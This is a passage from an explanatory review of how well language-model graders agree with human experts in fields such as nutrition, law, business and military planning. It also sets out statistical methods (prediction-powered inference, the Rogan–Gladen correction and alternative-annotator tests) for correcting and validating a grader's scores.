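| Grader and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Grader acting as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

The grader's figures are all multiples of 4 percent, so they seem to be based on 25 questions per field. If so, telling the grader to act as an expert made it agree with the experts on only one more question in each field, which could easily be chance. The pattern also suggests that the researchers compared the grader with one combined expert verdict per question. In that case the grader did worse than the table implies, because a typical expert would match the combined verdict of ten colleagues more often (probably about 80 percent of the time) than any one colleague's verdict.

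Szymanski and colleagues found that the grader often overlooked problems that experts raised in their comments. One dietitian objected to an answer that didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. The grader also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts worried that too much detail would confuse or frighten a client. These findings rest partly on explanations that the grader wrote after choosing an answer.

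Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed with lay people because lay people had helped to train it. Developers tune chat models on people's ratings of answers, and few of those raters are dietitians, so the grader may have learned what general readers like. A simpler explanation is that the grader may lack the knowledge to tell whether a claim about carbohydrates is true, and so, like a lay person, judges the answer by its detail, structure and tone. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. Under either one, a firm learns little about the grader's accuracy when staff outside the profession find its verdicts sensible.

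### The Polish appeal chamber exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take an exam that includes a 50-question test and a written judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models took both parts under the candidates' time limits, and the official examining committee marked the judgments.

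GPT-4.1 got the models' best result on past test papers, 88.4 percent, using a system that searched statutes and earlier rulings. With the same system, it got 74 percent on the real 2025 test. The committee had expected more than 90 percent. The score may have dropped because the team had chosen the system that did best on the past papers, or because the difficulty of the questions had changed, as the committee told them.

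All three models failed the written judgment, which had a pass mark of 50 out of 100. Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o grade the same judgments, giving it the committee's marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Committee's mark | Grader's mark | Use of legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, grader (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
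| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The grader scored three judgments written by language models 51, 60 and 77 points too high, and it overscored the worst one the most. Bielik, a small Polish model, dated its judgment earlier than the appeal it was deciding. Claude cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1 resolved a legal problem that wasn't in the case. The grader gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for its use of the law.

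The grader's marks for language were much closer to the committee's. It gave each of the three models 8 out of 10, while the committee gave them 7, 7 and 3. The grader seems to have marked the law as sound because the legal prose was competent. Even the committee thought the law was sound at first, and changed its mind only on closer reading.

A correct reference was much more useful to GPT-4o on Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions, where it mostly had to compare a figure and a few steps. A legal judgment can go wrong in ways the reference doesn't cover, such as citing an invented article of law. The Polish criteria were also broad. One was whether the model used "existing, necessary and applicable laws", which a grader can check only by looking up each citation.

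The study covers only three judgments and one grader, from 2024. The committee gave a single joint mark, so nobody knows how far its members disagreed. But ordinary disagreement between examiners is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points on every judgment.

### Thai bar examiners

Graders did much better on the mock Thai bar exam. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three examiners and 26 graders mark the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions.

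Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters and marks on a scale, measures agreement within each group. It was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three main graders, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Nearly all the difference came from one question, where the marking rules don't settle how to mark answers that, like C1, omit the decisive section. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups.

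A high alpha among graders shows only that they agree with one another, so their correlations with the examiners are more useful. The average correlation between pairs of examiners was 0.60. Claude's average correlation with the three examiners was 0.68, Gemini's was 0.64 and GPT-5.4 Pro's was 0.57. The three graders gave an average mark of 6.1 out of 10, against the examiners' 5.8, so there was no inflation like that in the Polish exam. These figures are rough because there were only 15 answers. The 95 percent confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

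On the three disputed answers, examiner A gave marks of 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 graders, 22 gave these answers an average of 5 or more, and three gave an average between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano was close to examiner A, with an average of 2.3, and even it gave one of the answers 5.5. A firm that chooses the grader that agrees best with a panel will therefore tend to get one that follows the majority, and its scores won't show that a qualified examiner would have failed some of the answers.

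Some of the cheaper graders had other problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every answer either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini often wrote that an answer's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then gave it a high mark because the conclusion was right.

Eight of the graders had also taken the exam, and an examiner had marked their answers without knowing that any were written by language models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that a model's exam result doesn't predict how it will behave as a grader, and that choosing graders by exam result would have picked the wrong ones. They base this on how much more closely each grader followed the two lenient examiners than the strict one. By average correlation with all three examiners, however, the three models with the best exam results (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro) were also the three best graders of the eight. This is some evidence, though from a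 small sample, that a grader should be able to answer the questions itself.

### Executive decisions

For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 tasks based on decisions from their own careers. Six models answered each task. Two experts then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked it against a checklist and ranked the six answers. This took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek v4-Pro, as the grader, filled in the same forms.

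Arnal and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 75 percent of pairs.

| Ranking based on | Two experts | Grader and one expert | Grader and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
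| Ratings of five qualities | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On all three forms, the grader agreed with an expert more closely than another expert did. This is probably because the grader applied one standard consistently, while the experts differed in taste and sometimes made mistakes. Arnal and colleagues dismiss the result as an artefact of the grader giving more extreme scores than the experts, but that explanation is doubtful because tau depends only on the order of the scores, which spreading them out doesn't change. Still, a grader could do fairly well on this measure just by recognising which answers came from the stronger models, without understanding the business problem.

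The extreme scores are a real problem for anyone who uses the scores themselves.

| Model | Experts' average rating | Grader's average rating | Grader bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | +0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | +0.20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | −0.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | −0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | −0.32 |

The grader ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, but the gap between the best and worst models was 1.82 points on its ratings and 1.10 on the experts'. A firm that required an average rating of 3 would have accepted Mistral Large on the experts' ratings and rejected it on the grader's. When a grader marks answers only as right or wrong, its mistakes usually shrink the gap between models, so whether a grader overstates or understates the gap depends on the kind of score.

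On the checklists, the grader scored every model lower than the experts did, but the gap varied widely. Fable 5 got 61.0 percent from the grader and 61.9 percent from the experts, while Mistral Large got 27.2 percent and 37.8 percent. Applying the same correction to every score therefore wouldn't bring the grader in line with the experts.

### Military planners

Mission analysis is the stage of military planning in which the staff define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had models write mission analyses from packets of ten to twelve documents, and graded them against checklists written by planning experts. Each checklist item covers one point, such as whether the analysis keeps the protection of civilians separate from a possible plan for regime change.

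Four qualified planners checked the grader, GPT-5.6, by marking 19 checklist items for each of ten analyses, or 190 verdicts each. They split evenly on 26 items. On the other 164, the grader matched the majority 78 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.54. The planners' average kappa with each other was 0.43, so the grader appears to do better than an individual expert.

But these two kappas aren't comparable. The 0.54 measures the grader's agreement with a majority of planners and leaves out the verdicts on which they were most divided, while the 0.43 measures agreement between individual planners on all the verdicts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report two fairer comparisons. The grader's average kappa with individual planners was 0.40, slightly below the planners' 0.43 with each other. Each planner's kappa with the majority of the other three averaged 0.52, and the grader's with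 the same majorities averaged 0.46. By both measures, the grader agreed with the planners almost as well as another planner did. Its scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose its prompt using the same 190 verdicts.

The grader was about equally reliable on facts stated in the documents and on conclusions the model had to infer. It did worst on items that describe a mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Kappa was 0.37 for ordinary mistakes and 0.21 for critical ones, compared with 0.49 to 0.83 for things an analysis should contain. Taken at face value, the grader reported a critical mistake in 45 percent of cases, while the expert majority reported one in 9 percent. Part of this gap is probably due to confusion, because "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present, and the researchers later found that they had worded some items the wrong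 way round. A firm that includes mistakes in its checklist should label them "present" or "absent".

Neither the planners nor the grader saw the original documents when they marked the analyses. The test therefore shows that the grader applied the checklist much as a planner would, but not that a high score means a sound analysis.

Agreement with the expert majority also depended on the grader, with a kappa of 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.34 for Claude Opus 5. The three graders agreed more with one another, with kappas of 0.61 to 0.70 on a much larger set of verdicts. Checking a grader against another grader would therefore have made it look much more reliable than checking it against planners did.

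### Two more favourable results

In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models draft judgments for Chinese appeal courts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the drafts from 0 to 5 on their verdict, facts, use of law and reasoning. Four legal experts scored a random sample of 50 cases, and the paper reports strong and highly significant correlations between their scores and DeepSeek-V3.2's on all four criteria.

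This result is encouraging because the task is close to the one on which the Polish grader failed. Yang and colleagues' grader had an easier job in one respect. It could compare each verdict with the real court's, and a draft that got the outcome wrong scored 0 for its verdict. The drafts also ranged widely in quality, which inflates any grader's correlation. The result's statistical significance adds little, because with 50 cases even a correlation of 0.45 is significant at the 0.1 percent level.

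More importantly, a correlation can't show that a grader is too lenient. If the grader had given every draft exactly one point more than the experts did, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The Polish committee's marks of 37, 30 and 8 and the grader's marks of 88, 90 and 85 have a correlation of 0.80, although the grader passed three judgments that had all failed. A correlation from three judgments means little, but a grader that is too lenient could also produce a high correlation across three hundred.

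The other favourable result comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for generating research ideas. Artiles and colleagues wanted to use GPT-5.5 to compare research reports written by an automated system, so they first tested it against people. They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI, and assigned five to each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants 68 percent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 58 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

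The evidence that the grader did better than a person is weak, because the 95 percent confidence interval for its 68 percent runs from 54 to 80 percent, which includes 58 percent. The people also agreed with each other only slightly more often than the 50 percent expected if they had chosen between two reports at random. They may have lacked the time or specialist knowledge to judge the reports well, or the reports may have been about equally good.

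### What a low ceiling excuses

A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading name. Suppose every question has a right answer, each expert finds it with probability p, and experts make their mistakes independently. On questions with two possible verdicts, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

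If each expert is right with probability p, a grader that is always right agrees with an expert at rate p. When p is 0.7, the grader agrees with each expert 70 percent of the time, while two experts agree with each other 58 percent of the time. Agreement between experts is lower because either one can be wrong.

For a grader that is right with probability g, the formula is:

agreement between grader and expert = gp + (1 − g)(1 − p)

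Artiles and colleagues' agreement rates of 58 and 68 percent give p = 0.7 for the experts and g = 0.95 for the grader, which would make the grader nearly perfect. But the lower end of the confidence interval for the 68 percent rate, 54 percent, gives g = 0.6, which would make the grader worse than the experts. When experts agree so little, even a large difference in the grader's quality changes the agreement rate only slightly, and ten pairs of reports are far too few to measure that change.

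The formula can also make a grader look worse. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader for GDPval agreed with professionals 66 percent of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. If every comparison had two possible verdicts, these figures would mean that the professionals were right about 82 percent of the time and the grader about 75 percent, a wider gap than the 5 points between the agreement rates.

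A grader's low agreement rate with experts is therefore acceptable if the experts agree with each other at a similarly low rate. For example, a firm shouldn't reject a grader for agreeing with each accountant on only 70 percent of client memos if the accountants agree with each other on 65 percent.

Even when experts disagree on some answers, a grader should be right on the ones where they agree. Accountants may disagree about whether a memo is too long for the client, but under the even-spread method none of them would accept $10,500 as the lease expense for 2023. If the firm combines both kinds of question in one agreement rate, disagreements about length can hide the grader's errors on figures. The firm should also report how often the grader is right when the experts are unanimous.

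Disagreement among experts also doesn't excuse a consistent bias in a grader. Experts who disagree at random can still give reliable averages over many answers, because their differences tend to cancel. In *EuroExec*, two experts' rankings of the same six answers often differed, yet the ten strictest and the ten most lenient experts produced nearly the same order of models. A grader that favours long answers makes the same mistake every time, so averaging over more answers won't remove it.

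Some disagreement between experts can also be fixed, such as the Thai examiners' dispute over the gap in their marking rules. In *EuroExec*, two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.29 when they rated general qualities and 0.52 when they used a checklist. A firm whose experts often disagree should therefore try making its criteria more specific before it accepts the disagreement. If the experts still disagree for good reasons, the grader can report how many of them would probably pass an answer, instead of giving a single verdict that hides the dispute.

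The ceiling also depends on how researchers combine the experts' verdicts, because matching any one expert is easier than matching the majority. To show that a grader is as good as an expert, researchers should compare both with the same standard, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did by holding out each planner in turn.

### What separates good results from bad

The studies used different measures, so the figures in this table are comparable across each row but not down a column.

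| Study and grader | Experts and sample | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 | 10 dietitians, 25 questions | 64% | 75% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 | 10 psychologists, 25 questions | 60% | 72% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, trained grader | Professionals in many occupations | 66% | 71% |
| Karp and colleagues, GPT-4o | Official committee, 3 judgments | Average mark 88 against 25 | One joint mark |
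| Akarajaradwong and colleagues, Claude 4.6 Opus | 3 bar examiners, 15 answers | Correlation 0.68 | Correlation 0.60 |
| Arnal and colleagues, DeepSeek v4-Pro | 47 executives and specialists, 413 tasks | Tau 0.47 to 0.51 | Tau 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | 4 military planners, 190 verdicts | Kappa 0.40 | Kappa 0.43 |
| Artiles and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 50 graduates, 10 pairs of reports | 68% | 58% |

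Most of the graders from 2026 agreed with experts nearly as much as the experts agreed with each other, or more, while the older graders fell short of that level. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the tasks also changed. Running a current grader on the three Polish judgments would test this directly, and it would take little work because Karp and colleagues already have the committee's marks. If the grader still gave 28 out of 30 for invented law, the problem would lie more in the task or the criteria than in the model.

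Specific criteria seem to help as well. The planners' checklist covered one point at a time, and the Thai examiners' reference answers listed the sections a candidate needed. The criteria were broader for the Polish grader, which had to award up to 30 points for the use of law in general, and for the dietitians and psychologists, who judged which answer was better overall. In *EuroExec*, which used both approaches on the same answers, agreement between grader and expert was highest with the checklist, although the difference was small.

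Graders are also better at ranking models than at scoring them accurately. DeepSeek v4-Pro ranked six models in the same order as the experts did, but its ratings differed from theirs by up to 0.4 points out of 5. This is accurate enough to choose between very different models, but two versions of a firm's own model may differ by less than the grader's error.

Like Enguehard and colleagues' fine-tuned contract grader, several of these graders had trouble with text that was present but wrong. GPT-4 missed harmful health advice, GPT-4o accepted invented law, and GPT-5.6 agreed least with the planners about mistakes. A newer grader may still have this problem even if its overall agreement with experts is high.

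A current grader would probably check whether the accounting firm's memo gives an expense of $7,875 about as well as another accountant would, because that task is closest to the planners' checklist. Deciding whether the memo's legal citations support its advice is closer to the Polish judgment, so the firm should leave that to an expert until it has tested its own grader on memos with citations it knows are false.

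## How to use expert labels to test and correct the grader

To test its grader, the accounting firm needs experts to label a sample of its model's answers as right or wrong. The firm can then use the same labels to correct the score that the grader gives to all the answers nobody has labelled. The steps are:

1. Draw a random sample of the model's answers.
2. Have two experts label each answer without seeing the grader's verdicts.
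3. Settle the experts' disagreements.
4. Measure the grader's true positive rate and true negative rate separately.
5. Revise the grader's prompt on one part of the sample and test it on another.
6. Correct the grader's score and report how uncertain it is.

Suppose the small model has written 1,050 client memos. The firm randomly selects 150 for the experts to mark, using 50 to revise the prompt and 100 to test and correct the grader. Only the grader marks the other 900.

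### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample has to be random because the labelled memos stand in for the unlabelled ones. If the experts read only memos that clients had complained about, the firm would learn how well the grader scores those memos but little about how well it scores the rest.

Practical guides disagree about how many experts to use. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, by the consultant Hamel Husain, recommends relying on one principal expert to keep the standard consistent. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers, accepts one expert as a start but warns that the grader will inherit that person's biases. Two experts can reveal a disagreement, and three can settle it by majority vote. For professional work, two seems the right minimum. With only one examiner, the Thai bar exam test would not have revealed the dispute over essay C1.

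Each expert should mark each answer pass or fail and write a short reason. hamel.dev argues against scales of 1 to 5 because nobody can explain what makes an answer a 3 instead of a 4. The written reasons help the firm work out why the grader and the experts disagree.

To save time, Google suggests that a language model could draft the labels and reasons for experts to correct. This is risky when the labels are used to test the grader, because an expert who has just read a fluent argument for $10,500 may accept the figure. The labels will then agree with the grader because a similar model influenced the expert. Reading the grader's reasoning is more useful after the labels are final. An expert at the software company Honeycomb told Husain that reading it made him notice he had been judging some edge cases inconsistently.

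The two experts then discuss the memos on which they disagree, and a third expert decides any they can't settle. The experts should add each ruling to the checklist so that the grader can apply it. The firm should keep the original verdicts to measure how often the two experts agreed.

Google advises revising the criteria until kappa between the experts reaches at least 0.61. This is a reasonable target, but it is harder to reach when most answers pass. A kappa of 0.61 requires about 80 percent agreement if each expert passes half the memos, and 93 percent if each passes 90 percent of them.

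Some memos may stay disputed. Leaving them out would make both the model and the grader look better, because disputed memos are probably among the hardest. The firm can instead calculate the score twice, once counting the disputed memos as right and once counting them as wrong.

### Two error rates and a fresh test

Suppose the experts pass 45 of the first 50 memos and fail 5. The grader fails only 1 of those 5. The experts' reasons show that it keeps overlooking dates, so the firm adds an instruction to check when each lease begins, along with two labelled memos as examples. The grader now fails 4 of the 5 wrong memos.

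That result is weak evidence of how the grader will perform on new memos, because the firm wrote the instruction with these 5 in mind. Husain needed three rounds of revision at Honeycomb to reach over 90 percent agreement with the expert, but the advice on hamel.dev is to calculate error rates only on data not used for revision. The firm therefore runs the revised grader on the other 100 labelled memos.

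| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Experts fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The true positive rate p is 81/90, or 0.9, and the true negative rate q is 5/10, or 0.5. The estimate of q is less certain because it is based on only 10 wrong memos. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.76, compared with about 0.82 to 0.95 for p.

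The final test Google recommends, on 15 to 20 fresh samples, is too small for a good model. If 10 percent of the model's memos are wrong, a batch of 20 will contain two wrong ones on average, and about one batch in eight will contain none. To estimate a true negative rate of about 0.5 to within 10 percentage points, the firm would need nearly 100 wrong memos, which means labelling almost 1,000 chosen at random. It could get more wrong memos by planting errors in good ones, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own, so they are better for revising the prompt than for measuring q.

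### Correcting the score

The grader passes 86 percent of the 900 unlabelled memos. If the firm treated this as the model's accuracy, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 84 to 88 percent and exclude the true accuracy, which is 90 percent in this example. Grading more memos would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score by estimating the grader bias from the labelled memos and removing it:

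corrected score = grader's average on unlabelled answers + average of (expert − grader) on labelled answers

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. On the 100 labelled memos, the experts' average is 0.90 and the grader's is 0.86, so the average difference is 0.04. The corrected score is 0.86 + 0.04 = 0.90. A real sample would rarely give exactly the true value, but the method is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many samples.

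It can still be imprecise. Dorner and colleagues give its variance, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = (variance of grader's verdicts) / N + (variance of the differences) / n

Here N = 900 is the number of unlabelled memos and n = 100 is the number of labelled ones. The variance of the grader's verdicts is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204. The difference is 1 for 9 percent of memos, −1 for 5 percent and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.04² = 0.1384. The standard error is √(0.1204/900 + 0.1384/100) = 0.039.

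If the firm ignored the grader and averaged the experts' 100 verdicts, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.030. The plain correction gives a less precise estimate than this because the grader disagrees with the experts on 14 memos in 100, while the model is wrong on only 10, which makes the grader's mistakes harder to estimate than the model's.

The remedy is to give the grader less weight:

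weighted score = experts' average + w × (grader's average on unlabelled answers − grader's average on labelled answers)

The formula gives the plain correction when w = 1 and the experts' average when w = 0. Suppose that in another random sample of 100 labelled memos, the experts pass 93 and the grader passes 90. The grader passes only 86 percent of the unlabelled memos, which suggests that the labelled ones were easier than usual. With w = 0.27, the formula lowers the experts' 93 percent by 0.27 × (90 − 86), or about 1 point.

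The best weight is the covariance between the expert and grader verdicts divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the grader's verdicts. The covariance is the share of memos that both pass minus the share expected by chance, or 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.036. This gives w = 0.036 / (1.111 × 0.1204) = 0.27 and a standard error of 0.028. In practice, the firm has to estimate the weight from the labelled memos, which adds some error.

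| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 900 memos | 86% | 0.012, but biased |
| Experts alone, 100 memos | 90% | 0.030 |
| Plain correction | 90% | 0.039 |
| Weighted correction | 90% | 0.028 |

The weighted correction has a 95 percent interval of 84.4 to 95.6, compared with 84.1 to 95.9 for the experts alone, so the 900 extra verdicts barely improved the firm's estimate of its model's accuracy. If the firm wanted only this score, it could have averaged all 150 expert labels, including those it used to revise the prompt, and gotten a standard error of 0.024.

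### Why a grader saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that this result is not a weakness of the particular method. For right-or-wrong verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the weighted correction with the best weight. Its gain depends on r, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts':

gain in effective sample size ≤ 1 / (1 − r²)

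For the memos, r = 0.036 / √(0.09 × 0.1204) = 0.35, so r² is 0.12 and the limit is about 1.14. Even with unlimited unlabelled memos, 100 expert labels would be worth only 114 labels. With 900 unlabelled memos, they are worth 112.

The grader would help much more if it were grading a weak model. If the model were right half the time and the grader had p = q = 0.9, r would be 0.8 and the limit would be about 2.8, so 100 expert labels could be worth up to 280.

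Under the factor-two theorem, if the grader's agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than the model's accuracy, then r² is at most 0.5. The gain is then at most a factor of two, so no unbiased method can save more than half the expert labels. The theorem applies to the memos, where the grader agrees with the experts 86 percent of the time and the model is right 90 percent of the time. It doesn't apply to the weak model, which is right only 50 percent of the time, because the grader agrees with the experts 90 percent of the time.

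A best case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model gets 10 of 100 memos wrong, and the grader also makes 10 mistakes, all of them correct memos that it fails. The grader catches every wrong memo, but only half of the 20 memos it fails are wrong, and the gain is 1.8. As the model improves, the gain in this best case approaches 2 but never reaches it. An agreement rate of 99 percent doesn't raise this limit if the model is right 99 percent of the time, because the grader's mistakes are as common as the errors it has to find.

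A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any gain. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a grader that passes 90 percent of the right memos and 90 percent of the wrong ones has an agreement rate of 82 percent and zero bias. But its verdicts carry no information about which memos are right, so the best weight for them is 0.

### Checks on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for real graders and models. On MMLU, where another model's answers again served as the key, the gain was below two, and often well below, except when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 graded the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader and expert preferences as the standard, the gain came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

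In the earlier studies reviewed, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50 percent. In 2018, essentially the same correction gained only about 10 percent when applied to automatic metrics like BLEU and ROUGE.

The most obvious way around the limit is to use a grader that makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four, although the actual gain may be far smaller. This is possible for tasks that are easier to check than to do, or that have enough data to train a specialised grader. A weak model may also be worth evaluating well, because many products use cheaper models.

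A grader can also give a probability instead of a verdict. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, the gain rose for every model they tried. The gain was slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5 percent less accurate than the grader, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

The theorem also assumes that the firm picks the labelled answers uniformly at random. The firm could instead sort the memos into groups, such as leases and deferred tax, and sample from each. This can help somewhat, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests, adding a grader to grouped sampling rarely more than doubled the effective sample size.

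Halving the number of expert labels may still be worthwhile. If each label takes an expert an hour, needing 100 labels instead of 200 saves 100 hours. But a firm whose model is better than its grader should budget for the same order of magnitude of expert labels as before.

### Correcting from the two error rates

The firm could also work backwards from p and q. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

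corrected score = (grader's score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

For the memos this gives (0.86 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.90, the right answer again. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's score s and in both error rates. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

√[s(1 − s)/N + (1 − b)² × q(1 − q)/m₀ + b² × p(1 − p)/m₁] / (p + q − 1)

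Here b is the corrected score, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers among the labelled ones. With 10 wrong and 90 right memos, the formula gives a standard error of 0.086, nearly three times the standard error from using the expert labels alone. Dividing by Youden's J, here 0.4, multiplies every sampling error by 2.5. The formula also does not directly use the fact that the experts passed 90 of the 100 memos.

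Ignoring that fact helps when the labelled answers are not a fair sample. If the firm deliberately labels many wrong memos to measure q better, prediction-powered inference becomes biased, because it relies on the labelled memos resembling the unlabelled ones. The Rogan–Gladen formula stays valid as long as the grader's error rate on right memos is the same in both sets, and so is its error rate on wrong memos. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased when the share of right answers differed between the sets.

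They also show how to divide the labels. For a grader whose error rates are low, the interval is shortest when the ratio of wrong to right answers is about:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/s − 1) × √[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

If a grader has p = 0.95 and q = 0.85 and gives a score of 70 percent, the ratio is 0.74, or about 43 wrong answers and 57 right ones in 100. The firm doesn't know which memos are wrong until an expert has read them, so it may have to label more than 100 to find 43 wrong ones.

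Lee and colleagues work out when this correction beats using the same expert labels alone. If p and q are equal and the grader can mark unlimited answers, the correction cannot do better, whatever the model's accuracy, unless both rates are above about 85 percent. At 90 percent, it does better only for models between 17 and 83 percent accurate. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition for the correction to do better, although stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini met it.

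### Accepting a little bias

Both corrections can vary widely when labels are scarce. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this variation by limiting which error rates the estimate may assume. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood estimation, finds the accuracy, true positive rate and true negative rate that best fit both the experts' labels and the grader's verdicts. The two rates must stay within ranges taken from the labelled sample. By default, each range is a 75 percent credible interval, which has a 75 percent probability of containing the true rate given the data. For the memos, p would have to be roughly between 0.85 and 0.93, and q between 0.34 and 0.66.

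If the true rates lie outside the ranges, the estimate will be biased. Shen and colleagues accept this bias in return for lower variance. With fixed values for the rates, they show that the reduction in variance outweighs the bias when labels are few. Adding labels reduces the variance but not the bias, so an unconstrained method is more accurate once there are enough labels.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method's mean squared error was up to about 9 percent lower than that of unconstrained methods. Also grouping answers by the grader's confidence, and estimating the rates separately for each group, increased the reduction to as much as about 30 percent. These gains are equivalent to having about 10 and 40 percent more labels. The factor-of-two theorem covers only unbiased methods, so it doesn't strictly limit this one, but the measured gains are still modest.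 The main tests paired small or old models with larger graders, which is easier than grading a specialist that may be better than the grader.

Constrained estimation is worth trying for a firm with 100 labels and some statistical help. A firm without that help can use the weighted correction, which is simpler and has errors that are easier to explain.

### Testing whether a grader can replace an expert

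A corrected score doesn't answer whether the grader is good enough to take an expert's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 answers. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, answer by answer, whether the grader or that person agrees more closely with the others. It then compares two shares:

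- the share of answers on which the grader does at least as well as the person
- the share of answers on which the person does at least as well as the grader

Ties count towards both shares. The grader wins against that person if the first share is significantly larger than the second minus a margin. It passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The margin reflects how much cheaper the grader is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, which is generous. Suppose the grader does worse than an expert on 15 of 100 answers, better on 10 and equally well on 75. The grader does at least as well as the expert on a 0.85 share of the answers, and the expert does at least as well as the grader on 0.90. The difference of 0.05 is within the margin, so the grader wins. A grader that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but it may still be somewhat worse than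 the expert.

Even so, graders often failed. Three of the ten datasets in the study had labels from experts. With a plain prompt, all six graders failed on two of these, one for comparing chatbot conversations and one for rating summaries. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed on the third, about emotional support for queer young people. Two graders passed on summaries when four worked examples were added to the prompt. Results also varied within a task. In images of skin lesions, the graders passed on features related to colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

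These models date from 2024. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) evaluates newer ones with a revised test that no longer requires the same people to label every answer, although each answer still needs at least three labels. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per answer, replaces one with the grader's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The grader passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, rises by no more than 10 percent, after allowing for chance. For example, if the human labels alone give an alpha of 0.60, it may fall to 0.56.

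Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as graders on 20 datasets. With step-by-step reasoning, the graders passed in 35 percent of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47 percent, though choosing the best of several prompts after seeing the results makes a lucky pass more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets with at least one prompt. About 100 answers were often enough.

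One dataset of images had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

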